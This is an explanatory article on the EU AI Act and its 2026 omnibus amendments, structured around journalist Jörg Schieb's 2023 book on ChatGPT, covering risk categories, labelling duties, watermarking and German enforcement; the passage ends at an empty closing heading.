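# Jörg Schieb on the EU AI Act and the regulation of artificial intelligence

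## Who Jörg Schieb is and how the AI Act sorts AI by risk

Jörg Schieb (born 25 November 1964 in Osnabrück) is a German journalist and author who has explained computers to the general public since the 1980s, first in guidebooks and later mostly on television and online. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its German names are KI-Verordnung and KI-Gesetz. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions take effect in stages over about three years, as Verch explained in *Anspruchsvolle Regeln für vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz*.

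The Act follows what officials call a risk-based approach, in which the legal duties attached to an AI system grow with the harm its use could do. A company that uses AI to filter its e-mail has almost no duties under the Act, while one that uses AI to sort job applicants has many, even if the two programs work in much the same way internally.

### Guidebooks, broadcasts and one book on ChatGPT

Schieb's early books introduced readers to operating systems such as Windows and then to the internet. How many books he has written and sold is uncertain, because the available figures come from pages promoting him as a speaker. b-future's *Jörg Schieb*, an undated profile, gives more than 130 titles and a total circulation of over 2 million copies. Digital X's *Jörg Schieb*, also undated, repeats the figure of 130. Both profiles praise him in almost the same words, so they probably draw on one text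 that he or an agent supplied, and their agreement does little to confirm the number of titles.

Schieb has worked mainly for ARD and WDR since the mid-1990s, according to b-future. ARD is the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters, and WDR is its member for North Rhine-Westphalia. The same profile lists a weekly segment called "Angeklickt" (roughly "Clicked On") on WDR television and the news channel Tagesschau24. He has also appeared in WDR's regional news programme "Aktuelle Stunde" and in ARD's national news, and has written for the WDR blog Digitalistan. From 2011 to 2014 he contributed to the advice programme "ARD Ratgeber: Internet", which ARD no longer broadcasts. Digital X calls him an "ARD Digital Expert". Both profiles use the present tense but are undated, so they are weak evidence that he still has the segment or the title in December 2026.

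Schieb's main text on artificial intelligence is *Der Digitalschock* ("The Digital Shock"), written with Peter N. Posch, a professor of finance in Dortmund. Schieb and Posch (2023) set out to explain ChatGPT and its rivals to readers with no technical background. Both men signed the preface, so the views in the book belong to both of them.

The sixth chapter, "Diese Spielregeln brauchen wir" ("These are the rules we need"), is the one relevant to regulation. One of its headings reads "Es braucht Regulierung von KI" ("AI needs regulation"), and another calls for an ethics commission. The authors therefore support some kind of regulation, but not necessarily the risk-based approach or specific duties for particular companies.

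Searches found no articles, blog posts or broadcasts in which Schieb discusses the AI Act itself, though some may exist. Any judgement about his position therefore has to start from the 2023 book. Its first chapter describes events of February 2023 as fresh news, but the EU's institutions agreed on the content of the Act only in December of that year and adopted it in 2024. Anything the book contains on the Act can therefore concern only a draft. The preface acknowledges that some of the content will be out of date by the time anyone reads it and refers readers to a website with updates.

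### From banned practices to spam filters

The AI Act sorts a program by risk only if it counts as an AI system. DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software, which follows fixed rules of the form "If A occurs, then do B". Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, a recommendation, a text or a decision. The law covers a mail program that has learned from millions of messages what spam looks like, but not one that blocks a list of addresses somebody typed in by hand.

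The AI Act sorts systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a set of questions and answers for the public. The risk level depends mostly on the purpose the provider intends for the system, and much less on how capable or large the system is.

The highest risk category consists of practices that Article 5 of the Act bans outright. They include systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2025. The AI omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, added prohibitions concerning intimate content and child sexual abuse material, according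 to *Mandanteninformation KI Omnibus*, a client briefing by the law firm SZA.

Short summaries tend to make the Act's bans sound more absolute than they are. *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a leaflet from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, gives real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces as an example of what the Act forbids. This is broadly right, but the ban concerns identification for law enforcement, and police may still use it in narrow cases, such as searching for a kidnapping victim or averting a specific terrorist threat, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves.

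High-risk systems are one level below the banned ones, and companies may sell and use them if they meet a long list of requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that already needs outside inspection under EU law, or is such a product itself, like the software in certain medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive fields that includes education, hiring, credit, access to public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

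The Annex III list has an exception that will probably cause a good deal of legal argument. A system in a listed field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts every CV into the same layout would plausibly qualify. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal traits such as reliability or performance at work.

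Other uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, carry only the transparency obligations in Article 50. These are meant to let people know when they are dealing with a machine or with certain material a machine made.

Everything else carries almost no duties. The exception is Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to every provider and deployer whatever the risk level. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since the omnibus, they need only promote such knowledge. *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from the Bavarian business association vbw, describes the new duty as a "Bemühenspflicht", a duty to make an effort.

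People usually draw this scheme as a pyramid with four levels, which is useful but partly misleading. The articles of the Act do not define categories called "limited risk" or "minimal risk"; those names come from explanatory material. The levels can also overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because it is used in hiring, and its provider must also make sure that applicants know they are talking to a machine. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are outside the pyramid and have their own rules.

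Other laws also apply to AI systems. The Commission's questions and answers call the Act the world's first comprehensive legislation on AI, while *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a paper by the German parliament's research service, has a chapter headed "Keine abschließende und umfassende Regulierung" ("No exhaustive and comprehensive regulation"). The two descriptions are compatible because the Act covers all sectors but leaves data protection, employment and discrimination law in place. Even a system in the Act's lowest risk category can break any of those laws.

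### Provider and deployer

The level of risk settles how much there is to do. Who has to do it depends on a distinction between two roles.

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer (in German, Betreiber) is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Wettbewerbszentrale, a German body that polices unfair competition, quotes this definition in its guidance on AI images, including the exception for people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who asks a chatbot for ideas for their own holiday is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

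Of the Act's definitions, "deployer" is the one most likely to surprise businesses, which may assume that the law only concerns companies that build AI. According to DIHK, the Act also concerns companies that sell AI or only use it internally. For example, a dentist's practice with an AI telephone assistant is a deployer.

A company can also take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system that somebody else built if it puts its own brand on the system or alters it substantially. The same happens if it uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. For example, an office manager might paste forty job applications into a general chatbot, which its maker may never have intended for hiring, and have the firm adopt this as its way of ranking candidates. On a straightforward reading of Article 25, the firm has then changed the system's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk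 system, with obligations designed for a software manufacturer. It is not yet clear how strictly authorities will apply this to small firms.

### Three programs in one company

A machinery maker in Westphalia might use one AI system to rank job applicants, another to answer customers' questions on its website, and a third to filter spam.

The ranking software, trained on earlier hiring decisions, scores each applicant using only their CV. It is high-risk because Annex III expressly names systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The escape clause does not apply, since scoring people on their personal characteristics is profiling. If the software tried to infer applicants' emotions from a video interview, it would fall under the bans, because the Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace.

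Most of the work then falls to the software house that sells it. As provider, it has to

- run a process for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life, and check that the training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, with particular attention to bias
- write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and supply instructions that the buyer can follow
- design the system so that a human can oversee it and overrule it, and so that it is suitably accurate and secure
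- assess whether all of this meets the law, sign a declaration that it does, attach the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database.

Providers of hiring software carry out that assessment themselves. Unlike a vehicle inspection, it doesn't require an outside inspector to examine the system before it goes on sale.

As the deployer, the machinery maker has fewer duties. It must use the software according to its instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, watch for problems and report them, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software in decisions about them. A rejected applicant can generally ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision. If the employer were a city administration instead of a private firm, it would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the software.

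None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the omnibus regulation (*Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI*, European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them. At the end of July, Bergt (2026) reported in the taz newspaper article *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* that further parts of the Act would take effect in early August, while important ones were postponed.

The customer-service chatbot is among the systems whose rules did take effect in August. Its provider must design it so that customers learn they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. A line at the top of the chat window is normally enough. Because this duty falls on the provider, a machinery maker that rents a finished chatbot can expect the notice to come with it. If the company has had the chatbot built for itself and runs it under its own name, the company is the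 provider and must add the notice itself. If it let the chatbot decide whether private customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would be running a high-risk system.

The spam filter brings no duty of its own, though the company should encourage its staff to understand the AI they use, and data protection law still applies to the e-mails. A spam filter can block a job application, which leaves the applicant worse off than someone the ranking software put last. The filter still belongs at the bottom of the pyramid because it wasn't intended for choosing staff. Sorting by intended purpose gives companies a rule they can apply in advance, but it doesn't account for accidental harm of this sort.

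Misjudging a system's risk level can be expensive. The maximum fine for a banned practice is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most breaches of a provider's or deployer's duties is 15 million euros or 3 per cent, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower figure in each case.

### Schieb's own examples, set against the categories

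No explanation by Schieb of these risk levels has been found, but his book with Posch gives everyday examples of AI at work that can be classified under the Act.

Schieb and Posch point out in the preface that AI did not begin with ChatGPT: "Schon lange ziehen Computersysteme im Hintergrund die Fäden" ("Computer systems have long been pulling the strings in the background"). They give two examples, the software that decides what appears in a social media feed and the software that decides whether somebody gets a loan. These suit lay readers, since most people have encountered both without seeing how they work. The Act lists software that assesses a private person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that sorts a feed. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommendation systems of the largest social networks to the list, but the final text left them out, and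 the Digital Services Act covers them instead. The preface makes no legal claim, and nobody could have known the outcome in early 2023, but a reader today would be wrong to conclude from it that the law treats the two examples as equally serious.

The book comes closer to the Act when it discusses chatbots. It opens with a cheerful two-page introduction, which the authors then reveal was written by ChatGPT from a two-sentence prompt, with only minimal corrections. The introduction claims that ChatGPT has a personality and behaves like a virtual human being. Some pages later, the authors contradict this in their own words. They write that a chatbot has no personality and feels nothing, whatever impression it may give, and that it calculates which answer is probably the right one. This is an effective way to teach, because the reader has just been taken in by a chatbot, but it is also a little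 risky, since anyone who stops reading early keeps the wrong idea. The duty to tell customers that they are chatting with a machine rests on the same observation, that fluent language makes people assume there is a person behind it.

In one passage of the first chapter, the authors come close to arguing for regulation. They write that people overestimate new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and that the inventors of the internet foresaw neither mass surveillance nor the commercial exploitation of data. They conclude that it is important to think about long-term consequences early and to keep the risks small. This is a fair challenge to any law that relies on a list of uses, because the list can include only those its drafters thought of. The Act addresses this problem in Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to Annex III if they fall within the fields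 already there and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Covering a danger in an entirely new field would require a change to the law itself.

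## Rules for generative AI and the duty to label its output

The AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, in addition to the transparency obligations in Article 50. A list of sensitive uses doesn't work well for these models because they aren't built for a particular use. The model behind ChatGPT can write a birthday poem, rank job applicants or draft a fake news report, and its maker doesn't know in advance which of these a customer wants.

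### What the makers of large models have to do

The Act distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, filters and other software. A software firm that sells customer-service chatbots usually rents its model from a much larger company and can't inspect it. To help such firms, Article 53 requires the model's provider to give them enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The provider must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

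Article 53 also contains duties that mainly benefit authors, photographers and publishers. Providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the machine-readable notices that rights holders use to keep their works out of data mining. They must also publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template requires them to name the large datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not to list individual works. A novelist may therefore learn that a provider scraped a certain website, but not whether her novel was included. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk, but they must still meet the duties on copyright and training data.

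These duties began on 2 August 2025. Kempe-Müller and Wybitul (2025) wrote in the financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung (*Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung*) that the Act's first sanctions would start on the same day. Sanctions under the Act did generally start then, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

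"Systemic risk" means, roughly, that a model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Nobody can measure that directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

A common rule of thumb gives the number of calculations as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter needs about two calculations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

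6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

which is just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the result is 1.8 × 10²⁵, well above it. The smaller model would also cross the line with about 16.7 trillion tokens.

In practice the smaller model might still cross the threshold, which applies to cumulative computation and so includes later rounds of training. An extra 11 or 12 per cent would be enough, and modern models often go through a good deal of further training after their initial training on text.

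A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies. If the argument fails, the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior.

One objection to the threshold is that it measures computing effort rather than danger. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer calculations, while cheaper hardware allows more and more models to exceed the threshold. Schieb and Posch report a forecast by the chipmaker Nvidia that AI would become a million times more powerful within ten years. Even if Nvidia exaggerated to promote its products, a fixed limit will quickly become outdated in an industry that expects such rapid growth. The Act partly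 addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

### Four duties to disclose

Most people are more likely to notice the effects of Article 50 than to read a model's documentation. The article's four transparency obligations apply to different people.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What they must do | Who should learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
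| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Design the system so that people know it is AI, unless that is obvious | The person talking to it |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a machine-readable way | Anyone with software that can read the mark |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits | Tell people that the system is running | The people it analyses |
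| 50(4) | Deployers who produce deepfakes or publish certain AI texts | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | Viewers, listeners and readers |

All four have applied since 2 August 2026. Heuking's *Who Must Label and What Risks Are at Stake* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes this as the third stage of the Act. SZA notes that the AI omnibus also changed the transition periods for systems already on the market. Providers whose image or text generators were on sale before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to build in the machine-readable mark.

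Sebastian Schrittwieser of the University of Vienna said in a television interview that people who use a chatbot must learn at first contact that they are dealing with a machine, and that a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. On the telephone, the notice has to be audible.

The marking in paragraph 2 is separate from the labelling in paragraph 4, though the two are easy to confuse. When somebody generates a picture with Midjourney, the company behind Midjourney must embed a signal in it that software can read but a person may not notice. If a business publishes the picture and it counts as a deepfake, the business must add a visible notice, such as "KI-generiert" ("AI-generated"). The magazine of ver.di (2025), a German trade union with many members in the media, explains this division well, but it is too broad in assigning the visible notice to "users" in general. The labelling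 duties cover professional activities and not purely personal ones, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out.

The marking duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. A spelling checker, for example, doesn't have to mark its corrections.

Paragraph 3 gets much less attention than the others. A shopping centre whose cameras estimate the age and sex of passers-by would have to inform them, for example with a sign at the entrance. Data protection law would also apply.

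Schneider (2026), in *KI-Kennzeichnung*, a Swiss opinion column, stresses that the labelling duty allows chatbots and AI pictures as long as people can recognise them. BVDW (2024), the association of Germany's digital industry, likewise wrote that the Act restricts deepfakes but does not prohibit them in principle. That is still true of most deepfakes, but the omnibus has since banned systems for making certain intimate and abusive ones.

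### How far the newsroom exception reaches

The rule on AI texts applies only to text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. Digitalzentrum Chemnitz, an advice centre for small firms, takes these to be political, social, economic or cultural subjects that matter to more than a specialist audience, even if the audience is only local. The rule would cover an AI-written report on a town's plans for a new bypass, but not a description of a cordless drill in an online shop.

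Even then, the publisher needs no label if a human has reviewed the text or an editor has had control over it, and if a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A website that publishes machine-written news without anyone checking it fails the first condition, even if someone takes responsibility for the site. Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be, so cases where an editor approves forty texts an hour will be hard to judge.

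For broadcasters, it matters that this exception covers only text. If a WDR newsroom has an AI system draft an online article, an editor checks it, and WDR takes responsibility for it, the article needs no label. If the newsroom illustrates that article with a realistic AI-generated video of a flood, the video needs a label, however carefully the editor has checked it. An interview with a foreign politician also needs a label if the newsroom translates it using an AI copy of the politician's voice. Even if the translation is accurate, listeners would think they were hearing the politician speak German.

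A lighter disclosure rule applies to deepfakes in obviously artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The makers must still disclose the deepfake, but they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, perhaps in the opening titles. The German government's press release *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* lists broadcasters, film and television productions and museums among those the new duties may affect. It also refers them to EU guidelines, a code of practice and a set of icons for labelling.

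### An advertisement and a joke

The machinery maker from Westphalia might use an image generator instead of a photographer to advertise its new milling machine. The generated picture shows the machine in a factory hall with two workers beside it. The hall and the workers don't exist, but the picture looks like a photograph.

The picture of the machine plausibly fits the Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers AI-made or AI-altered images that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Most people would not call it a deepfake, because they use the word for faked videos of a chancellor or a film star. Freelens, a German photographers' association, warns its members that the legal term is much wider than the everyday one and expects that only the courts will settle the details. Die Kavallerie (2026), a communications consultancy,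 goes further and tells clients to assume for now that any photorealistic image may be a deepfake.

That advice is cautious and isn't settled law. TU Dortmund has given its staff a more nuanced rule for the university's website. An AI picture of a flower meadow needs a label only if visitors could take it for a photograph of the campus. Comic-style drawings don't count as deepfakes, but heavily retouched interiors do. The advertisement needs a label under this rule too, because it shows a real product in what looks like a real place. The company could argue that an advertisement is obviously a creative work, but this would only let it place the notice more discreetly.

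If an agency made the picture, the agency must label it, at least on the wording of the Act, because it used the AI system. The agency and its client would do well to agree in their contract who adds the notice. A picture that shows a safety guard the real machine lacks is misleading advertising even if it is labelled "AI-generated".

If the marketing manager uses the same image generator at home to make a picture of her father on the moon and sends it to the family chat, she is acting privately, so she is not a deployer and doesn't have to label it. The generator's provider must still put the machine-readable mark into the picture, because that duty doesn't depend on who is using the tool. If she then posts the picture on the company's page to promote a sale, the private exception no longer covers her, though it is unclear whether a man on the moon would "falsely appear authentic". Other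 laws still apply to private use, so a humiliating fake of a classmate can violate the classmate's rights even though the AI Act requires no label for it.

### What a missing label can cost

Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, which greatly reduces their maximum fine.

- A carmaker with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is far more than 15 million.
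- A joinery with a turnover of 2 million euros could face at most 60,000, because 3 per cent of its turnover is far less than 15 million.

The two figures are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for practically every small firm. Without the special rule, the joinery's maximum would be more than seven times its annual turnover. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate, so the fine for forgetting a notice under one picture should be far below the maximum.

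### What Schieb tells users about ChatGPT and fakes

In 2023, three years before the Act required such disclosure, Schieb and Posch told readers that ChatGPT had written their introduction. The introduction would probably not need a label even today, because the two authors corrected it and a publisher took responsibility for it, which would satisfy the exception for text. To surprise the reader, they disclosed ChatGPT's role only after the reader had finished the introduction. Where Article 50 applies, the notice must come no later than the first exposure.

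The authors then assure readers that they wrote the rest of the book themselves. They add that ChatGPT could not have done so, because its training ended in April 2021 and did not cover later events. That would have prevented ChatGPT from writing about the spring of 2023 unaided, but it could still have written a passage on the history of chatbots, which would not have needed recent knowledge. There is no particular reason to doubt the authors, but readers have only their word for it, as with almost any text that carries no label.

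The fifth chapter of Schieb and Posch's book, whose title begins "Die Realität verschwindet" ("Reality is disappearing"), has sections on deepfakes, chatbots as a "turbo" for fake news, and "Das Ende der Wahrheit" ("The end of truth"). The headings show that the subject worried them, or at least that they expected it to worry readers, but not what they wanted done about it. The bookseller's description says that society needs new rules because AI work and human work will be ever harder to tell apart, but this is advertising copy and they may not have written it. Searches found no text or broadcast in which Schieb discusses labels, so it is unknown what he wants labelled or whether he expects labels to work.

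Schieb and Posch tell everyone to try ChatGPT for themselves, approve of people experimenting with it, and say that using such a tool takes practice. They also say that a chatbot only calculates likely answers, but add in brackets that researchers are not certain of this, a caveat that popular books often leave out.

They also tell a story that shows a limit of labelling, although they don't use it for that purpose. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard with a short clip in which Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope had taken one in 2004. Everybody who saw the clip knew that the answer came from an AI system, since the clip advertised one, but they still had to check whether it was true, as readers of labelled text do.

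### Whether the marks survive

An alternative to marking AI output is to use software that detects it from the content alone. OpenAI tried this for text in January 2023. By its own figures, its classifier recognised 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. Among 1,000 texts, half of them AI-written, it would have flagged 130 AI texts and 45 human ones, so about a quarter of the flagged texts would have been written by people. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July. Detectors have improved since, but so have the models that generate the text, which is a good reason to mark AI output when it is created.

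One of the two main ways to label AI output is to attach a signed record to the file, stating which tool made it. Content Credentials, an industry standard for such records, uses a cryptographic signature so that a checker can tell if somebody has tampered with the record. But the record isn't part of the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and some platforms strip such data when users upload a file.

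The other way is a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is in the picture, it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. But in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures and then had another AI model restore them. For one watermark that had resisted ordinary editing, this removed 93 to 99 per cent of the marks, and the pictures still looked much the same. The finding matters most for determined forgers, since hardly anyone does this to a picture by accident.

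Text is harder to watermark than images because it has less room for a hidden signal. A text watermark makes the model favour certain words, and a thorough rewrite or a translation can weaken this pattern until the detector no longer finds it.

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". A study for the European Commission (2026) reviews metadata, signatures and watermarks as ways of meeting the duty for images and video. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. Google and OpenAI both intend to combine Content Credentials with Google's watermark SynthID, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*. A shared standard would also make checking easier, because a newspaper can't read a watermark without the right detector and can hardly try a separate one for each company.

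An interviewee in a newsletter by iRights.Lab (2026), a Berlin think tank, asked for a uniform symbol that nobody can remove and that stays with the content wherever it goes. No current technique can deliver this. People can also run open models on their own computers and switch the marking off, sometimes by deleting a line of code.

The headline of Rudl (2026), *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht*, an article on the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, calls the new transparency deceptive. The worry is that people who get used to labels may start to treat unlabelled content as real, and a forger only has to leave the label off. *Neue KI-Kennzeichnungen*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection bodies, makes the more modest claim that labels offer orientation but don't guarantee that content is genuine. That seems the right way to explain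 labels to the public.

Labels are still worth having, mainly because most AI pictures come from estate agents, advertisers, museums and newsrooms rather than forgers. These publishers can be identified and want to avoid fines. If they label their pictures, people will mistake far fewer artificial pictures for photographs, even if propagandists ignore the law. Honest publishers benefit too, since a newsroom that reliably labels its AI images gives viewers a reason to believe its other pictures.

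The invisible marks can also help when the person uploading a picture doesn't disclose that it is AI-generated. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent labels for deceptively realistic fakes among the measures very large platforms should use to reduce risks, as a paper by the research service of the Bundestag (2024) explains. A platform that finds a watermark in an upload can add the visible label itself. This would catch people who forget or don't bother to label their pictures, and some who mean to deceive, since not every forger will remove the watermark.

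## Does regulation protect citizens or hold back European innovation?

A law can both protect people and slow companies down, so the dispute over the AI Act is largely about how much it does of each. Schieb gave his answer in 2023, when he and Posch called for AI regulation in *Der Digitalschock*. Searches found no later text or broadcast in which he returns to the question, so it is unknown whether he has changed his mind.

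### Schieb's answer in 2023

The harms that worried Schieb and Posch are easier to identify than the rules they wanted. They give loan decisions and internet surveillance as examples, and add more generally that AI can both benefit and harm us but will not disappear again. The introduction also warns about privacy, security and ethics, but ChatGPT wrote it. Schieb and Posch left the warning in, so they presumably had no objection to it, but it is poor evidence of what Schieb himself fears.

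In some of their chapter headings, Schieb and Posch ask what AI should be allowed to do, whom it serves, and whether it will be for everyone or create new monopolies. The worry about monopolies can support either side of the dispute. Someone who distrusts large American companies may want strict rules for them, but may also fear that only such companies can afford to comply.

The first chapter contains very little about Europe's position. It describes Google and Microsoft fighting for supremacy in Silicon Valley, and China and the United States for global technological leadership, but does not mention Europe there. The passage does not blame regulation for Europe's absence or recommend that Europe join the race. The chapter also reports Elon Musk's view that AI is more dangerous than the atomic bomb, alongside much more optimistic views, and comments that somehow everyone is right.

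Searches found no passage where Schieb names a cost of regulation to European firms, although the book's headings promise large economic gains from AI, including a four-day week at full pay. They also found no comment by him on the AI omnibus, in which the EU had to decide how much protection to delay in order to lower costs.

### What the omnibus changed

The European Parliament adopted its position on the omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the law took effect in time to stop the main high-risk duties from starting that August. Mittelstand Cafe's *EU AI Act* (2026), an item on a business news portal, gives the end of 2027 as the new deadline and advises companies not to wait for it. There are two new deadlines, however, because the Act treats sensitive uses and regulated products separately.

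| Subject | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to promote it |
| AI-made intimate images without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Ban on systems that make them, under set conditions |
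| Relief for smaller companies | Small and medium-sized firms | Small mid-caps as well |

The European Parliament and the Council justify the delay by saying that technical standards were not ready and national authorities had not yet been set up, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Standards matter because the Act's wording is general. For example, it requires hiring software to be suitably accurate, and a standard would specify which tests the manufacturer should run. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, it has to devise its own tests and hope that the authority accepts them.

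The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, also state that the level of protection will not fall. This is mostly true of the text, since the duties on high-risk systems remain largely the same. But somebody who applies for a job in the spring of 2027 will have less protection, because the Act will not yet require risk management or human oversight for the employer's ranking software.

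For some software, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless someone significantly changes the design later. If a vendor launches a ranking program in November 2027 and makes no such change, employers may be able to use it for years outside these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but private employers have no such deadline.

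The argument for weakening the literacy duty is less convincing. According to the recitals, a strict duty burdened small companies in particular, and companies should make knowledge of AI a strategic priority with or without a law. But the old duty was expensive mainly for companies that didn't already train their staff. The omnibus does ask the Commission and the member states to help with training and information, which may be more useful to a joinery with eight employees than the threat of a penalty.

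Small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized firm but have fewer than 750 employees and stay below certain financial limits. The omnibus extends several privileges to them, including the lower ceiling on fines. For example, a sensor manufacturer with 600 employees and a turnover of 120 million euros used to face a maximum fine of 15 million euros for most breaches. The maximum is now 3 per cent of its turnover, or 3.6 million euros.

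The omnibus also narrows the term "safety component", which decides whether many AI systems in products are high-risk. Software that keeps a lift's doors from closing on a passenger still has a safety function, but software that only sends the empty lift to the busiest floor does not. The omnibus also lets the Commission waive particular duties where product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice.

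The omnibus was mainly meant to relieve providers, but in one area it made the Act stricter and placed a real burden on them. It bans programs intended for making sexual images of people without their consent, often called nudify apps, and programs intended for making child abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions against them. Examples of precautions in the recitals include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse.

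One change could help both sides. Testing whether ranking software puts applicants of Turkish origin at a disadvantage requires data on applicants' origin, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect bias, under strict safeguards. The omnibus extends this to deployers and to other AI systems, but only where strictly necessary. This makes it more likely that somebody will notice discrimination against applicants, but it also means that more companies will handle very private information.

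### Who enforces the Act in Germany

Most of these rules depend on national authorities, which member states had to name by 2 August 2025. Germany missed the deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed at the end of 2024, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. A ministry draft of the implementing law followed in September 2025. The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on the government's bill on 23 March 2026. Kilian (2026) submitted a written statement for it, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, on behalf of Germany's association of AI companies.

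The law's short name is KI-MIG, and its full German title refers to both market surveillance and the promotion of innovation. The bill gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, which most Germans know as the regulator of telephone and electricity networks. A market surveillance authority can demand a system's documentation, examine the system, order a company to correct or withdraw it, and impose fines.

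The Bundesnetzagentur would share this work with other authorities. Under the bill, it would supervise the ranking software in a private company, while the financial regulator BaFin would supervise a bank's credit scoring and the existing product safety authorities would cover lifts. Data protection authorities keep their powers over personal data in all three cases. Corinna Visser reported for Table.Media that the industry association Bitkom called the structure in the ministry's draft pragmatic, while others called it a thicket. Both descriptions are fair, because a bank can keep dealing with an authority it knows, but a customer with a complaint first has to find out which authority is responsible.

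AI used by police, migration authorities and courts raises a more serious problem, because there the state supervises itself. Under the Act, this supervision should fall to data protection authorities or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The bill gives it to an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, known as UKIM. One speaker at the Science Media Center briefing said this might violate EU law and accused Germany of knowingly implementing the Act wrongly because it disliked the general direction. If a court decided that the chamber isn't independent enough to qualify, citizens could find that the supervisor of police AI had never had a proper legal basis.

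The same speaker's first demand was money for the authorities. This funding matters because providers of hiring software assess their own products, so an inspector's visit may be the only outside check. An agency with too few specialists would have to rely on the providers' own documents.

### Legal uncertainty against enforceable rights

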